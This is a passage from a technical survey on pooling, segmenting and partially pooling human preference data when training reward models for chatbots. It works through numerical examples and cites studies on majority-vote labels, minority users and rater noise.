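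The result depends on several assumptions:

- The shared features can represent every person's reward function exactly.
- People's weights vary substantially in every direction. If almost nobody in the training data cares about humour, for example, the program can't learn a humour feature, and a newcomer who does care about it will be poorly served.
- The data determine the features uniquely, apart from rotations that make no difference to predictions.
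- The comparisons cover the kinds of reply that the finished system will give.

### How many segments?

The trade-off in choosing the number of segments depends on how much the people within each segment differ. Park and colleagues measure this with label discrepancy, which compares two sets of answers. A reward function gives each set an average log-probability, and the label discrepancy is the largest difference between the two averages across all the reward functions the model allows. If it is zero, none of these functions fits one set better than the other.

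For a single question under the Bradley–Terry model, label discrepancy is the difference between how often a person and their segment choose A, multiplied by the largest reward gap allowed between A and B. This is because the log-probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B equals the reward gap between them. If the person chooses A 70% of the time, their segment chooses it 50% of the time and the largest gap is 2, the discrepancy is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

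For the segment algorithm described earlier, Park and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 limits the average reward that people lose. With K segments, k shared features and n answers per person, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the limit is

[ kK ln(n/k)/n + (average discrepancy between each person and their segment)² ]^(1/4)

The first term is variance, which increases with the number of segments. The second is bias, the error from treating different people as the same, which decreases as segments become more uniform. The theorem needs all the assumptions listed above, plus a stronger version of the last one, which requires the data to be informative, for every person, about any way the system might behave.

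Because of the fourth root, halving the variance part of the limit takes about 16 times as many answers per person, compared with four times for individual weights. Adding more people doesn't reduce that part, although in practice a segment's preferences are easier to estimate when it has more members. The limit is this conservative partly because it has to hold for any assignment of people to segments that the program might produce. The theorem doesn't prove that segment models learn more slowly than individual models.

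A simpler, invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose people's weights for one attribute are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a program divides this range into K equal segments and is given each person's segment. The average squared error from differences within segments is then 1/(3K²). As in earlier examples, one answer gives an estimate with a variance of 4, so the squared error in a segment's estimated preferences is about 4K divided by the total number of answers. Everyone answers eight questions.

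| Segments | Error from differences within segments | Total error, 50 people | Total error, 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.161 | 0.021 |

The best number of segments is four with 50 people and eight with 400. In general, it grows with the cube root of the total number of answers, so doubling the number of segments takes eight times as many answers. Because people's tastes vary continuously here, there is no true number of segments.

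The table makes segments look better than they would be in practice, because the program is given each person's correct segment. A real program would put many people in the wrong segment, since an estimate from one person's eight answers has a standard error of 0.71, while each of eight segments is only 0.25 wide.

### Deciding whose answers to include

A program can also avoid fixed segments and decide, for each person, whose answers are similar enough to borrow. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, do this with a set of comparisons collected in advance. Their program first estimates each user's weights from that user's answers alone, along with a margin of error. It connects two users if

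distance between their estimates < threshold − (sum of their margins of error)

The program then pools each user's answers with those of everyone directly connected to them. A higher threshold brings in more data, but also more people whose preferences differ. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to

√d × (1 + threshold × √N₁) / √λ

Here d is the number of weights, N₁ is the number of pooled answers from people with different preferences, and λ measures how much the pooled answers reveal about the aspect of the user's preferences they cover least.

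Suppose λ is 25 for a user's own answers. Leaving out √d, the limit is 1/√25 = 0.20. Adding answers from people with identical preferences might raise λ to 100, which halves the limit to 0.10. If a threshold of 0.5 also lets in 100 answers from people with different preferences and λ rises to 200, the limit becomes (1 + 0.5 × 10)/√200 ≈ 0.42. This is a weaker guarantee than the 0.20 from the user's own answers alone.

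If users form groups whose members have identical preferences, and the threshold is no larger than the smallest difference between groups, the program never mixes groups and N₁ is zero. In practice, nobody knows that difference in advance.

The connection rule is safest for people who have answered many questions. If two users each have a margin of error of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the program can't connect them even if their estimates are identical. People with few answers, who would benefit most from pooling, are left with only their own data. The formula for the margin is also very conservative. With 100 users and 95% confidence, reducing the margin to 0.2 would take more than 37,000 comparisons per user, even with a single feature. Anyone using the method would probably have to set narrower margins by trial and error.

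In experiments on simulated data and TL;DR summaries, Liu and colleagues' method lost 61% less reward than ordinary k-means clustering. A version that asks the user extra questions about the least-covered aspect of their preferences lost 58% less reward than one that asks random extra questions. Liu and colleagues also prove that one well-chosen answer can be worth as much as d ordinary ones when the existing data are very uneven.

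### What can single answers reveal about disagreement?

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that when each answer to a single question comes from an anonymous person who must choose A or B, you can learn only the average preference, no matter how many answers you collect. This result doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for people's choices.

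If 60% of answers favour A, at least three explanations fit equally well:

| Population | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with themselves when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A six times out of ten | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference, so they choose at random | 48% | 40% |

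Repeated answers from the same people can distinguish the first two populations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, when A counts as +1 and B as −1, the gap between the two disagreement rates is half the variance of people's lasting preferences. The gap is 48 percentage points and the variance is 0.96 in the first population, while both are zero in the second.

Repeating the question can't show how many people have no preference. That requires another kind of answer, such as "no preference" or "neither". The proof also assumes that a person's first and second answers are related only through their preferences. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

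Theoretical guarantees again require much more data than simulations do. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a program that had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise or ask for more information. For the margins in that simulation, their guarantee would require more than 9,000 pairs of repeated answers per question. The simulated program reliably chose the right action with at most 64 pairs, 512 single answers and up to 64 answers that allowed "no preference".

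### Different populations with the same comparisons

Answers to several questions contain more information, but not always enough. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two populations that rank four options, a, b, c and d. Each population has two segments of equal size.

| | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
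| Population 2 | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

In both populations, half the people prefer a to b, half prefer c to d, and everyone prefers a and b to c and d. Every pairwise comparison therefore gives the same totals for both populations, and so does asking people to rank any three of the options.

The difference matters when a program makes recommendations to individuals. People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in population 1, but prefer d to c in population 2. A program that assumed the wrong population would make the wrong recommendation every time. Asking each person about both pairs would show which population they belong to.

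Despite this example, *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that one comparison per person is almost always enough to determine a population with two segments. The result requires at least five options and assumes that each segment follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random has zero probability of being one. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) had proved a similar result for data that also include choices from larger sets of options.

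Four options are too few for two segments. Each segment has three independent utilities, because only differences in utility matter, and the segments' relative size is also unknown, so there are seven unknowns but only six pairs of options. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

Inferring segments relies on the exact form of the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if everyone had the same utilities, and 73% chose a over b and 73% chose b over c, then 88% would choose a over c. A mixture of two segments usually deviates from this pattern, and the segments can be inferred from the deviations. If people's choices follow some other formula, a program could mistake the resulting deviations for a second segment.

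Zhang and colleagues also assume that the program knows the exact share of people who would choose each option, which would take infinitely many answers. Oh and Shah's populations show how much this assumption matters. People in their segments never make mistakes, which is possible in the Bradley–Terry model only if utilities are infinitely far apart. But similar populations with finite utilities can be almost as hard to distinguish.

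Suppose each segment gives its four options, from best to worst, utilities of 8, 6, 2 and 0. The two populations' totals then differ by less than 1 percentage point at most. For example, 99.8% of people in population 1 choose a over c, compared with 99.1% in population 2. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 on which population is correct would take about 700 single answers to the most useful questions. If each person compared both a with b and c with d, about four people would be enough.

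### Are binary comparisons enough?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, who developed EM-DPO, doubt that binary comparisons are enough to separate groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says their argument applies to data without additional structure.

Their view is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because the two rest on different assumptions. Assuming that there are two segments and that both follow the Bradley–Terry model adds a lot of structure. Without that structure, a program needs to know which answers came from the same person. A choice among three options helps because it links two comparisons, since someone who picks a from a, b and c prefers a to b and a to c. Three-way questions don't solve the problem completely, though, because Oh and Shah's two populations also give identical answers to them.

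When each person gives several answers, Oh and Shah's algorithm can work out each segment's preferences from which pairs and triples of answers tend to come from the same person. It requires the segments to be clearly different and the comparisons to link all the options. The number of people needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options requires at least eight times as many people. In their example with two equally large segments, doubling the number of answers from each person halves the number of people needed.

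### Knowing the segments and placing a person in one

A perfect description of the population doesn't show which segment a particular person belongs to. In the 90/10 population, a newcomer whose first answer is B, which the minority usually prefers, has only a 19% probability of belonging to the minority. If the program already knows both segments' preferences exactly, more answers from other people would not change this probability.

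The number of answers needed to place someone in a segment depends on how many segments there are and how reliable each answer is. Telling eight equally common segments apart requires 3 bits of information, or three perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers. If people choose the option they like more only 73% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.16 bits, so a program needs at least 19 answers to be nearly certain of someone's segment, or at least 38 if there are 64 equally common segments.

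A survey that asks each person one question can therefore help a company design a set of presets, if its assumptions about how people choose are right. Choosing a preset for a particular customer usually requires more answers from that customer.

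## When does pooling hide real differences between people's values?

Pooling hides a real difference when a program treats lasting disagreement as random error, or when it has so little data from an unusual person that other people's answers outweigh theirs. Developers can lose the difference when they choose whose answers to collect, merge those answers into labels, train the model, or combine predictions.

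### What an average conceals

Suppose, as Barreto and colleagues do, that 51% of people prefer one reply to a question and 49% prefer the other. Complete pooling represents this as a utility gap of ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. The gap is the same whether everyone is almost indifferent or two groups each detest the reply the other prefers.

As their game with two replies showed, the benefit of knowing who the user is depends on which of these is true. If z is the probability that a particular user prefers the first reply, knowing the user raises the average chance of satisfying them by

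average of max(z, 1 − z) − max(average z, 1 − average z)

If 51% of users always choose the first reply and the rest always choose the second, the gain is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. If half the users choose the first reply 70% of the time and the other half choose it 32% of the time, the average is still 51%, but the gain is 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18. If every user chooses the first reply 51% of the time, the gain is zero.

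Training a chatbot on the pooled rewards can turn a tiny gap between two replies' rewards into a large gap in how often it gives them. The standard method multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its earlier behaviour. If it used to give the two replies equally often, it will give the majority's reply 60% of the time when β is 0.1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.01. At 98%, the 49% of users who prefer the other reply almost never see it.

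### Pooled training as a vote

With more than two options, complete pooling can go against the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any utility.

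Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to the other two by | Average | Utility in the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (against B), 60% (against C) | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% (against A), 100% (against C) | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% (against A), 0% (against B) | 20% | 0 |

The pooled model ranks B first, although most people like A best. It predicts that 42% of people would choose A over B, but 60% do. B gets a high utility because everyone prefers it to C. The model has only one number per reply, so it cannot also represent that most people prefer A to B.

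C changes which option comes first, even though it is nobody's favourite. A would have come first if people had compared only A and B, or if they had compared A with each of the others but never B with C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the general problem, which is that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head.

B may still be a sensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring compromises and ranking polarising replies lower, which can protect a minority. But a developer who pools the data uses this rule without having deliberately chosen it, and the reward model contains no record of the split.

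The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

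Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Pooled training does recover it when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. Information about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because people differ far more in how much they value it than they do for most other information. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous because it caters to the people with the most extreme ones.

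People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. The data would then misrepresent what most people think of B.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that seems to contradict the Borda finding. Pooled training does respect majorities if only one person judges each pair, but the "majority" for each pair is then a single answer. In the example, the person who compares A with B has a 40% chance of preferring B, so the result guarantees that pooled training agrees with the recorded answers but not that it agrees with the population.

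Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply for 4% of these prompts, the one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The conflict here was between two instructions rather than two groups of people, but the combined model had the same difficulty because it had no information about which standard each rater had applied.

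### Merging several answers into one label

Disagreement can disappear before training starts if a developer replaces several people's answers with the majority's. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, the workers disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

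The researchers trained one language model on the majority labels and another on the proportion of workers who chose each label. Both matched the majority label on about 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. That gap could appear even if the models lost no one's values, because the majority of three people is hard to predict when opinion is divided. If each worker has a 60% chance of calling a post hateful, the majority will call it hateful about 65% of the time, so even a perfect model could predict the majority label for such posts only about 65% of the time.

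A third model had a separate output for each of 106 workers, but it did worse on disputed posts, matching 55% of the majority labels. Before making a prediction, it averaged the 106 outputs, which pooled the workers again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this step can hide minority views the model has learned. Recording who gave each answer helps only if the model uses that information when it makes a prediction.

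Training on majority labels also made the model more confident about judgments that people disagree on. When the models misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, the one trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71%, compared with 50% for the one with separate outputs.

The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On borderline posts, pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with about as much overlap as pairs who agreed. This suggests that they noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. But nobody labelled the same post twice, so we can't tell from the data whether each person's threshold would stay the same.

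In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for several acceptable answers to each question instead of a single best one. Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot replies to 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work. Each question had three replies, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not. For 85 questions (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of their raters, so picking only one would discard a reply that most raters had accepted.

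The 79% figure is weaker evidence of hidden values than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-supported replies. Chua and colleagues argue that participants did not accept replies indiscriminately, because those who accepted more replies agreed with the majority about as often as the others did. Still, someone who accepts two replies is content with either, so choosing one does not override that person's values.

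The participants' written reasons are more informative. One question was whether to use Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a practical reply, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A system that always gave the practical reply would satisfy these raters but omit a perspective that two of them valued.

### Whose answers the program learns from

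A prior learned from an unrepresentative sample biases the starting estimate for every new user. Barreto and colleagues note that pooled training reflects the target population only if the raters are representative of it. Partial pooling has the same weakness, although a user's own answers can gradually correct the bias.

In the two-segment model of the 90/10 population, a minority member had to give about seven answers before the average evidence outweighed the prior. If the minority made up only 2% of the people who supplied the training data, the odds against belonging to it would start at 49 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and a minority member would have to give about twelve answers. If the training data came from no minority members, the model might have no segment for them.

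Groups of raters can disagree even when they share a country and language. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared screened experts with ordinary crowd workers, using pairs of chatbot replies that two people from each group had judged. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners for 9.2%. In a second data set, where the groups were a benchmark's creators and outside experts, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

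Chance could explain some of this. Suppose everyone came from one population in which 82% preferred one reply and 18% the other. If two people agreed on a winner, and two other people also agreed on one, the two winners would still differ about 9% of the time. Across the full data set, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs of replies, so individual answers varied a lot.

Jha used three language models as judges, and they agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha first suspected random errors in the labels, but dropped this explanation because the most consistent judge had the smallest gap. The cause remains unknown. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge may therefore unintentionally introduce one group's preferences.

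None of this was visible in the overall results, because both groups ranked the six chatbots in each data set in the same order. Jha calculates that switching groups would change the order of at least two chatbots 28% of the time in a ranking of six, 86% of the time in a ranking of ten and almost always in a ranking of twenty. Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that a reward model trained on the individual answers would suit both groups.

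### How personalised models treat unusual users

A shared prior pulls unusual people towards the majority until they have answered enough questions, as the 90/10 example showed. Personalised reward models can have a similar problem even without an explicit prior, because people with common tastes supply most of the data that shapes the models' shared parts.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this with two data sets of simulated users, who each supplied 20 comparisons. In the first, PersonalLLM, they defined the minority as the 15 of 100 users whose preferences the others shared least. In the second, each of 500 users liked one of five writing styles. One style had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and the three minority styles had 5% each. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

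| Method | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | Writing styles, majority | Writing styles, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 87.9 | 56.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |
| Variational preference learning | 86.7 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 30.9 |
| Group preference optimisation | 88.8 | 34.0 | 78.2 | 33.7 |
| Learned code for each user | 89.3 | 70.3 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Learned code, with extra weight on minority users | 90.1 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
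| PAFO | 91.1 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

Variational preference learning and group preference optimisation both infer a user's tastes from example comparisons, yet they did worse for the minority of users in PersonalLLM than a model that ignored who the user was. A method with accuracy below 50% usually predicted the opposite of what these people wanted, as it would if it assumed they shared the majority's tastes.

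The minority's preferences were not inherently hard to learn. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model further on minority users alone, its accuracy rose to 86.7% for PersonalLLM's minority but fell to 74.5% for the majority. Their own method, PAFO, trains a specialised model for each group, then teaches a single model to imitate whichever specialised model suits each training user. The developer needs to know the groups only during training. PAFO does only slightly better than simply giving minority users extra weight. For PersonalLLM's minority, it made 5 more correct predictions out of 300, which could be chance.

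Learning a code for each user made the largest difference. With the writing styles, it more than doubled the minority's accuracy and left the majority's almost unchanged. Unlike a completely pooled model, one that tracks who gave each answer can therefore express a minority view, even if it relies heavily on other people's data.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested preference models on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model failed to predict this user's preferences, a separate model trained only on this user's data succeeded, and a shared model with a personal code for each user succeeded only partly. The shared model did best on average across all users, though. The data set had about 333,000 comparisons in total, so each separate model had far more data than a real person could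 provide.

Evidence from real people is more reassuring. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that summarizes the user's tastes before it scores a reply. The paper sorts PRISM participants into groups with similar preferences, each with between 18 and 930 comparisons. Accuracy was 65.3% when every comparison counted equally and 65.2% when every group did, so accuracy was not noticeably lower for small groups on average. Individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%, but some of that spread must be chance, since a score based on 18 comparisons has a standard error of about 11 points.

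This does not rule out poor results for people with rare tastes, because the method's own clustering formed the groups and may have put such people in large ones. The PRISM data may also contain few strong personal differences for pooling to hide, as Eldagla and colleagues' results suggested.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned anything personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on replies written to meet or miss a particular user's needs. The best models chose correctly 70–75% of the time without any information about the user, because most people share many of these needs, such as a clear structure. A model given the user's actual criteria scored about 98%. The gap between these figures is the accuracy a model would lose by treating everyone alike.

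### How segments erase small groups

A segment model can represent a minority well if the minority gets its own segment, but minimising the average error may group the minority with other people instead. Suppose 97% of people have taste weights spread evenly between 0 and 2, the other 3% have a weight of −1, and the model has two segments. Giving the minority its own segment leaves an average squared error of 0.32. Splitting the majority in half and putting the minority with the lower half reduces the error to 0.14. The lower segment's average weight is then +0.41, so the model recommends things to the minority that they dislike.

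More segments or more data about the minority can fix this, but finding such a small group would lower the program's average error only slightly. The minority's error is large, at about 2.0 per person, but because the group is 3% of the population, it adds only 0.06 to the average.

Segments can also hide differences between their members. The P-GenRM paper found that people in the same group shared some preferences but differed in others. One person's criteria can even change from topic to topic. In the paper, a language model inferred that one participant valued creativity and variety in a music recommendation, but instead valued openness to different viewpoints in a response to a question about moral responsibility.

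Segments based on ethnicity or region are especially risky when the subject is political. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep the special privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). Overall, 49% favoured keeping them and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A chatbot that assigned these majority views to everyone in each group would misrepresent up to 27% of the Malay respondents and 35% of the East Malaysians.

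### When disagreement is noise

Modelling people separately has the opposite risk, because it can make noise look like values. If 100 people with no opinion answered five related questions by tossing a coin, about six of them would choose the same side every time. Without pooling, a model would assign those six strong preferences. Fitting a hierarchical prior to all 100 people would show little consistent difference between them and pull the estimates for those six back towards indifference.

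Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers used to train chatbots do not express real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. People can also interpret the same question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may disagree about the word rather than about what they value.

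In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a data set about harmful requests, participants rated pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In about 17% of pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

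These results show that a single answer can be a poor guide to someone's values. Still, most repeated ratings were fairly stable, with 80% of those in PRISM differing by less than 15 points. Some disagreement between people may therefore be lasting, although how much depends on how far they differ from each other.

Removing inconsistent raters to reduce noise could also remove people with minority values. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that noise biases the results. But people with more permissive views may look less consistent because they make finer distinctions, while someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering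 would discard a real difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

A hierarchical model handles random inconsistency more gently, by giving each answer less weight when answers are noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise term is not enough, because different causes need different remedies. For example, developers should discard answers from people with no opinion, but rewrite a question that people understand in different ways. Their objection is strongest for errors that follow a pattern. If half the raters saw one wording and half saw another, a hierarchical model could treat the effect of the wording as a lasting difference between people.

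### Is borrowing worse for moral values than for tastes?

None of these studies directly compares how much pooling distorts moral values and everyday tastes. The same statistical methods apply to both, and a program that knows little about someone has to start from some assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers are especially common when questions concern values. If so, a hierarchical model would rely more on other people's answers for moral questions than for simple tastes, and a developer would need more answers from each person to identify a sincere minority view.

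A mistake about values can do more harm than a mistake about tastes, however. Someone who gets the wrong sushi recommendation can ignore it, but a student who never hears about the Pell Grant may not know anything is missing and so cannot correct the system. Counting the people a model serves badly does not measure this harm. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, only a minority of users are affected, but they lose far more than the majority gains.

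Moral judgments also often affect people other than the user. A platform has to make one decision for everyone about whether to remove a hateful post, and that decision affects the post's target as well as its readers. Personalisation cannot settle the decision, so the platform needs a rule for combining people's judgments. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a graded scale of harm instead of a sharp line between hateful and offensive, and human review of posts on which raters disagree. They also want raters to include members of the targeted communities, but warn that the work exposes those members to more abuse and so requires consent, fair pay and mental-health support.

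Respecting every individual preference can do harm too. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that performed well on tests of safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its test scores fell by up to 20% with two sets of simulated users who disagreed strongly, but hardly changed with real annotators of Reddit summaries, who agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. Dong and colleagues also warn that personalised chatbots could reinforce people's biases and deepen political divisions. A developer could therefore adapt a chatbot's tone and level of detail to each user while keeping the same limits on dangerous requests for everyone.

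## How can a designer tell whether to pool, segment or do both?

The most direct test is to fit each kind of model to part of a data set and compare how well it predicts the rest. Four other checks help explain the result and find people the winning model serves badly. All five require a record of who gave each answer.

### Do people differ more than their answers vary?

The first check compares T, the variance of a taste weight across people, with s, the variance of an estimate based on one answer. If everyone gives n answers, the earlier shrinkage formula gives a person's own data a weight of

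B = r / (1 + r), where r = nT/s

If r is below 0.1, B is below 9%, and complete pooling loses little on average. If r is above 10, B is above 91%, and separate models do almost as well as partial pooling. Partial pooling helps most between these values. In the 90/10 population, where T/s is 1/16, that range is about 2 to 160 answers per person.

The ratio can be low even when a small group has very different preferences. If 1% of people have a weight 2 units away from everyone else's, the variance is only 0.04. With s = 4 and ten answers per person, r is about 0.1, so the check would favour complete pooling even if that 1% want the opposite of everyone else.

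### Which model predicts best?

For the second check, the designer holds back some answers from every person to see how well each model serves existing users, and leaves some people out of the fitting entirely to see how well it serves newcomers.

| Result on existing users' held-back answers | Likely explanation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling predicts as well as any other model | People are alike, or gave too few answers to reveal their differences | One model for everyone |
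| Partial pooling beats complete pooling and no pooling | People differ, but each gave few answers | A hierarchical prior |
| No pooling matches partial pooling | Each person gave many answers | Separate models, with a prior for newcomers |
| Segments beat partial pooling | People form distinct groups, or their answers are very noisy | Segments |
| Segments with variation inside them predict best | People form groups whose members also differ | Both |

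A small lead in accuracy can be due to chance. Suppose 200 people each have ten held-back answers, and two models make different predictions for 10% of those answers. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The designer should also tune the strength of shrinkage on a separate set of answers, because in the tyre study stronger shrinkage alone changed which model won.

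A useful control is to predict each person's answers with a model fitted to someone else, as Eldagla and colleagues did with PRISM. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model has learned nothing specific to the person it was fitted to.

### Who gets the errors?

The third check sorts people into bands by their distance from the population mean and compares the models' errors within each band. If partial pooling reduces the error for most people but raises it for those furthest from the mean, the prior is overriding unusual preferences. The designer can then ask those people more questions, limit the shrinkage or try a prior with several centres.

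A designer should use separate sets of answers to sort people, fit the models and score them, because noise makes some ordinary people look unusual. After four answers each in the 90/10 population, 46% of the people whose own estimates are −1 or lower belong to the majority. Shrinkage helps these people, which can hide the harm it does to minority members in the same range.

### Do the estimates have several peaks?

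A histogram of people's estimated weights may show groups as separate peaks. Two groups of equal size with bell-shaped estimates produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the groups have weights of +1 and −1, and the error variance is the usual 4/n for n answers per person, this takes more than four answers from each person.

Shrinkage can hide the peaks when some people have answered more questions than others. Suppose three-quarters of the people in these two groups gave 2 answers and the rest gave 20. A histogram of their separate estimates is about 40% higher at +1 and −1 than at zero. A hierarchical prior shrinks each estimate toward the mean, leaving a third of the original distance for people with 2 answers and five-sixths for people with 20. The shrunken estimates then form a single peak at zero, although nobody has a weight near zero.

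A histogram of how often each person chose A shows any groups more clearly if it includes only people who gave many answers. With very few answers per person, it can show false peaks. If everyone answers the same question three times, each person can choose A only 0, 1, 2 or 3 times, so the histogram has at most four bars whether or not groups exist.

### Do the same segments appear twice?

For the last check, the designer looks for segments separately in two halves of the data. The halves can contain different people, to test whether the same kinds of segment appear in both, or different answers from the same people, to test whether each person lands in the same segment both times.

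Agreement between the halves needs a correction for chance. If 90% of people fall into one segment and 10% into the other, two unrelated assignments would match for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of people, so a match of 85% would be weak evidence.

Segments can also reappear when no distinct groups exist. If tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a two-segment model will split people at about zero every time. Such segments may still be useful as presets, but it would be misleading to describe them as two kinds of people. A real segment can fail to reappear if it is small. One with 5% of 200 people has only about five members in each half, which may be too few to find.

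### The Oralytics design study

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a message before the user normally brushes, and a sensor in the toothbrush records any brushing that follows. The algorithm learns from health behaviour, not stated preferences, so it could favour messages that work but people dislike.

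In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used simulations before a trial to choose between one model per user, one for every four users and one for all 72. They did this because each participant would be in the trial for 70 days, or 140 decisions, and they could not change the algorithm once the trial began.

They built the simulated users from an earlier study that recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days. One model for the whole population could not reproduce how much these people varied, so they fitted a model to each person. Nobody in the earlier study had received messages, so the researchers worked with health experts to choose plausible effects for them to have.

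The same data show why the first check has to measure the right quantity. Average brushing times had a variance of 1,416 between people, compared with 1,161 within one person. Both figures seem to exclude missed sessions, since their sum is close to the variance among sessions in which people brushed. At that ratio, a person's own data would get 55% of the weight after a single session.

But the algorithm has to learn how much a message changes someone's brushing, not how long they usually brush. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 5 seconds across people, while one person's brushing time, counting missed sessions as zero, has a standard deviation of 70 seconds. Even at the end of the trial, after 140 decisions, half of them with a message, an estimate of the effect from that person's data alone would have a standard error of about 12 seconds. Their own data should therefore get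 only 15% of the weight.

Pooling also did better in the simulations. The table shows average brushing time in seconds for the researchers' preferred version, which used a linear model of brushing.

| Simulated users | One model per user | Clusters of four | All 72 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects vary by person, stable habits | 97.2 | 99.8 | 101.3 |
| Effects vary by person, habits change over time | 99.7 | 102.3 | 104.0 |
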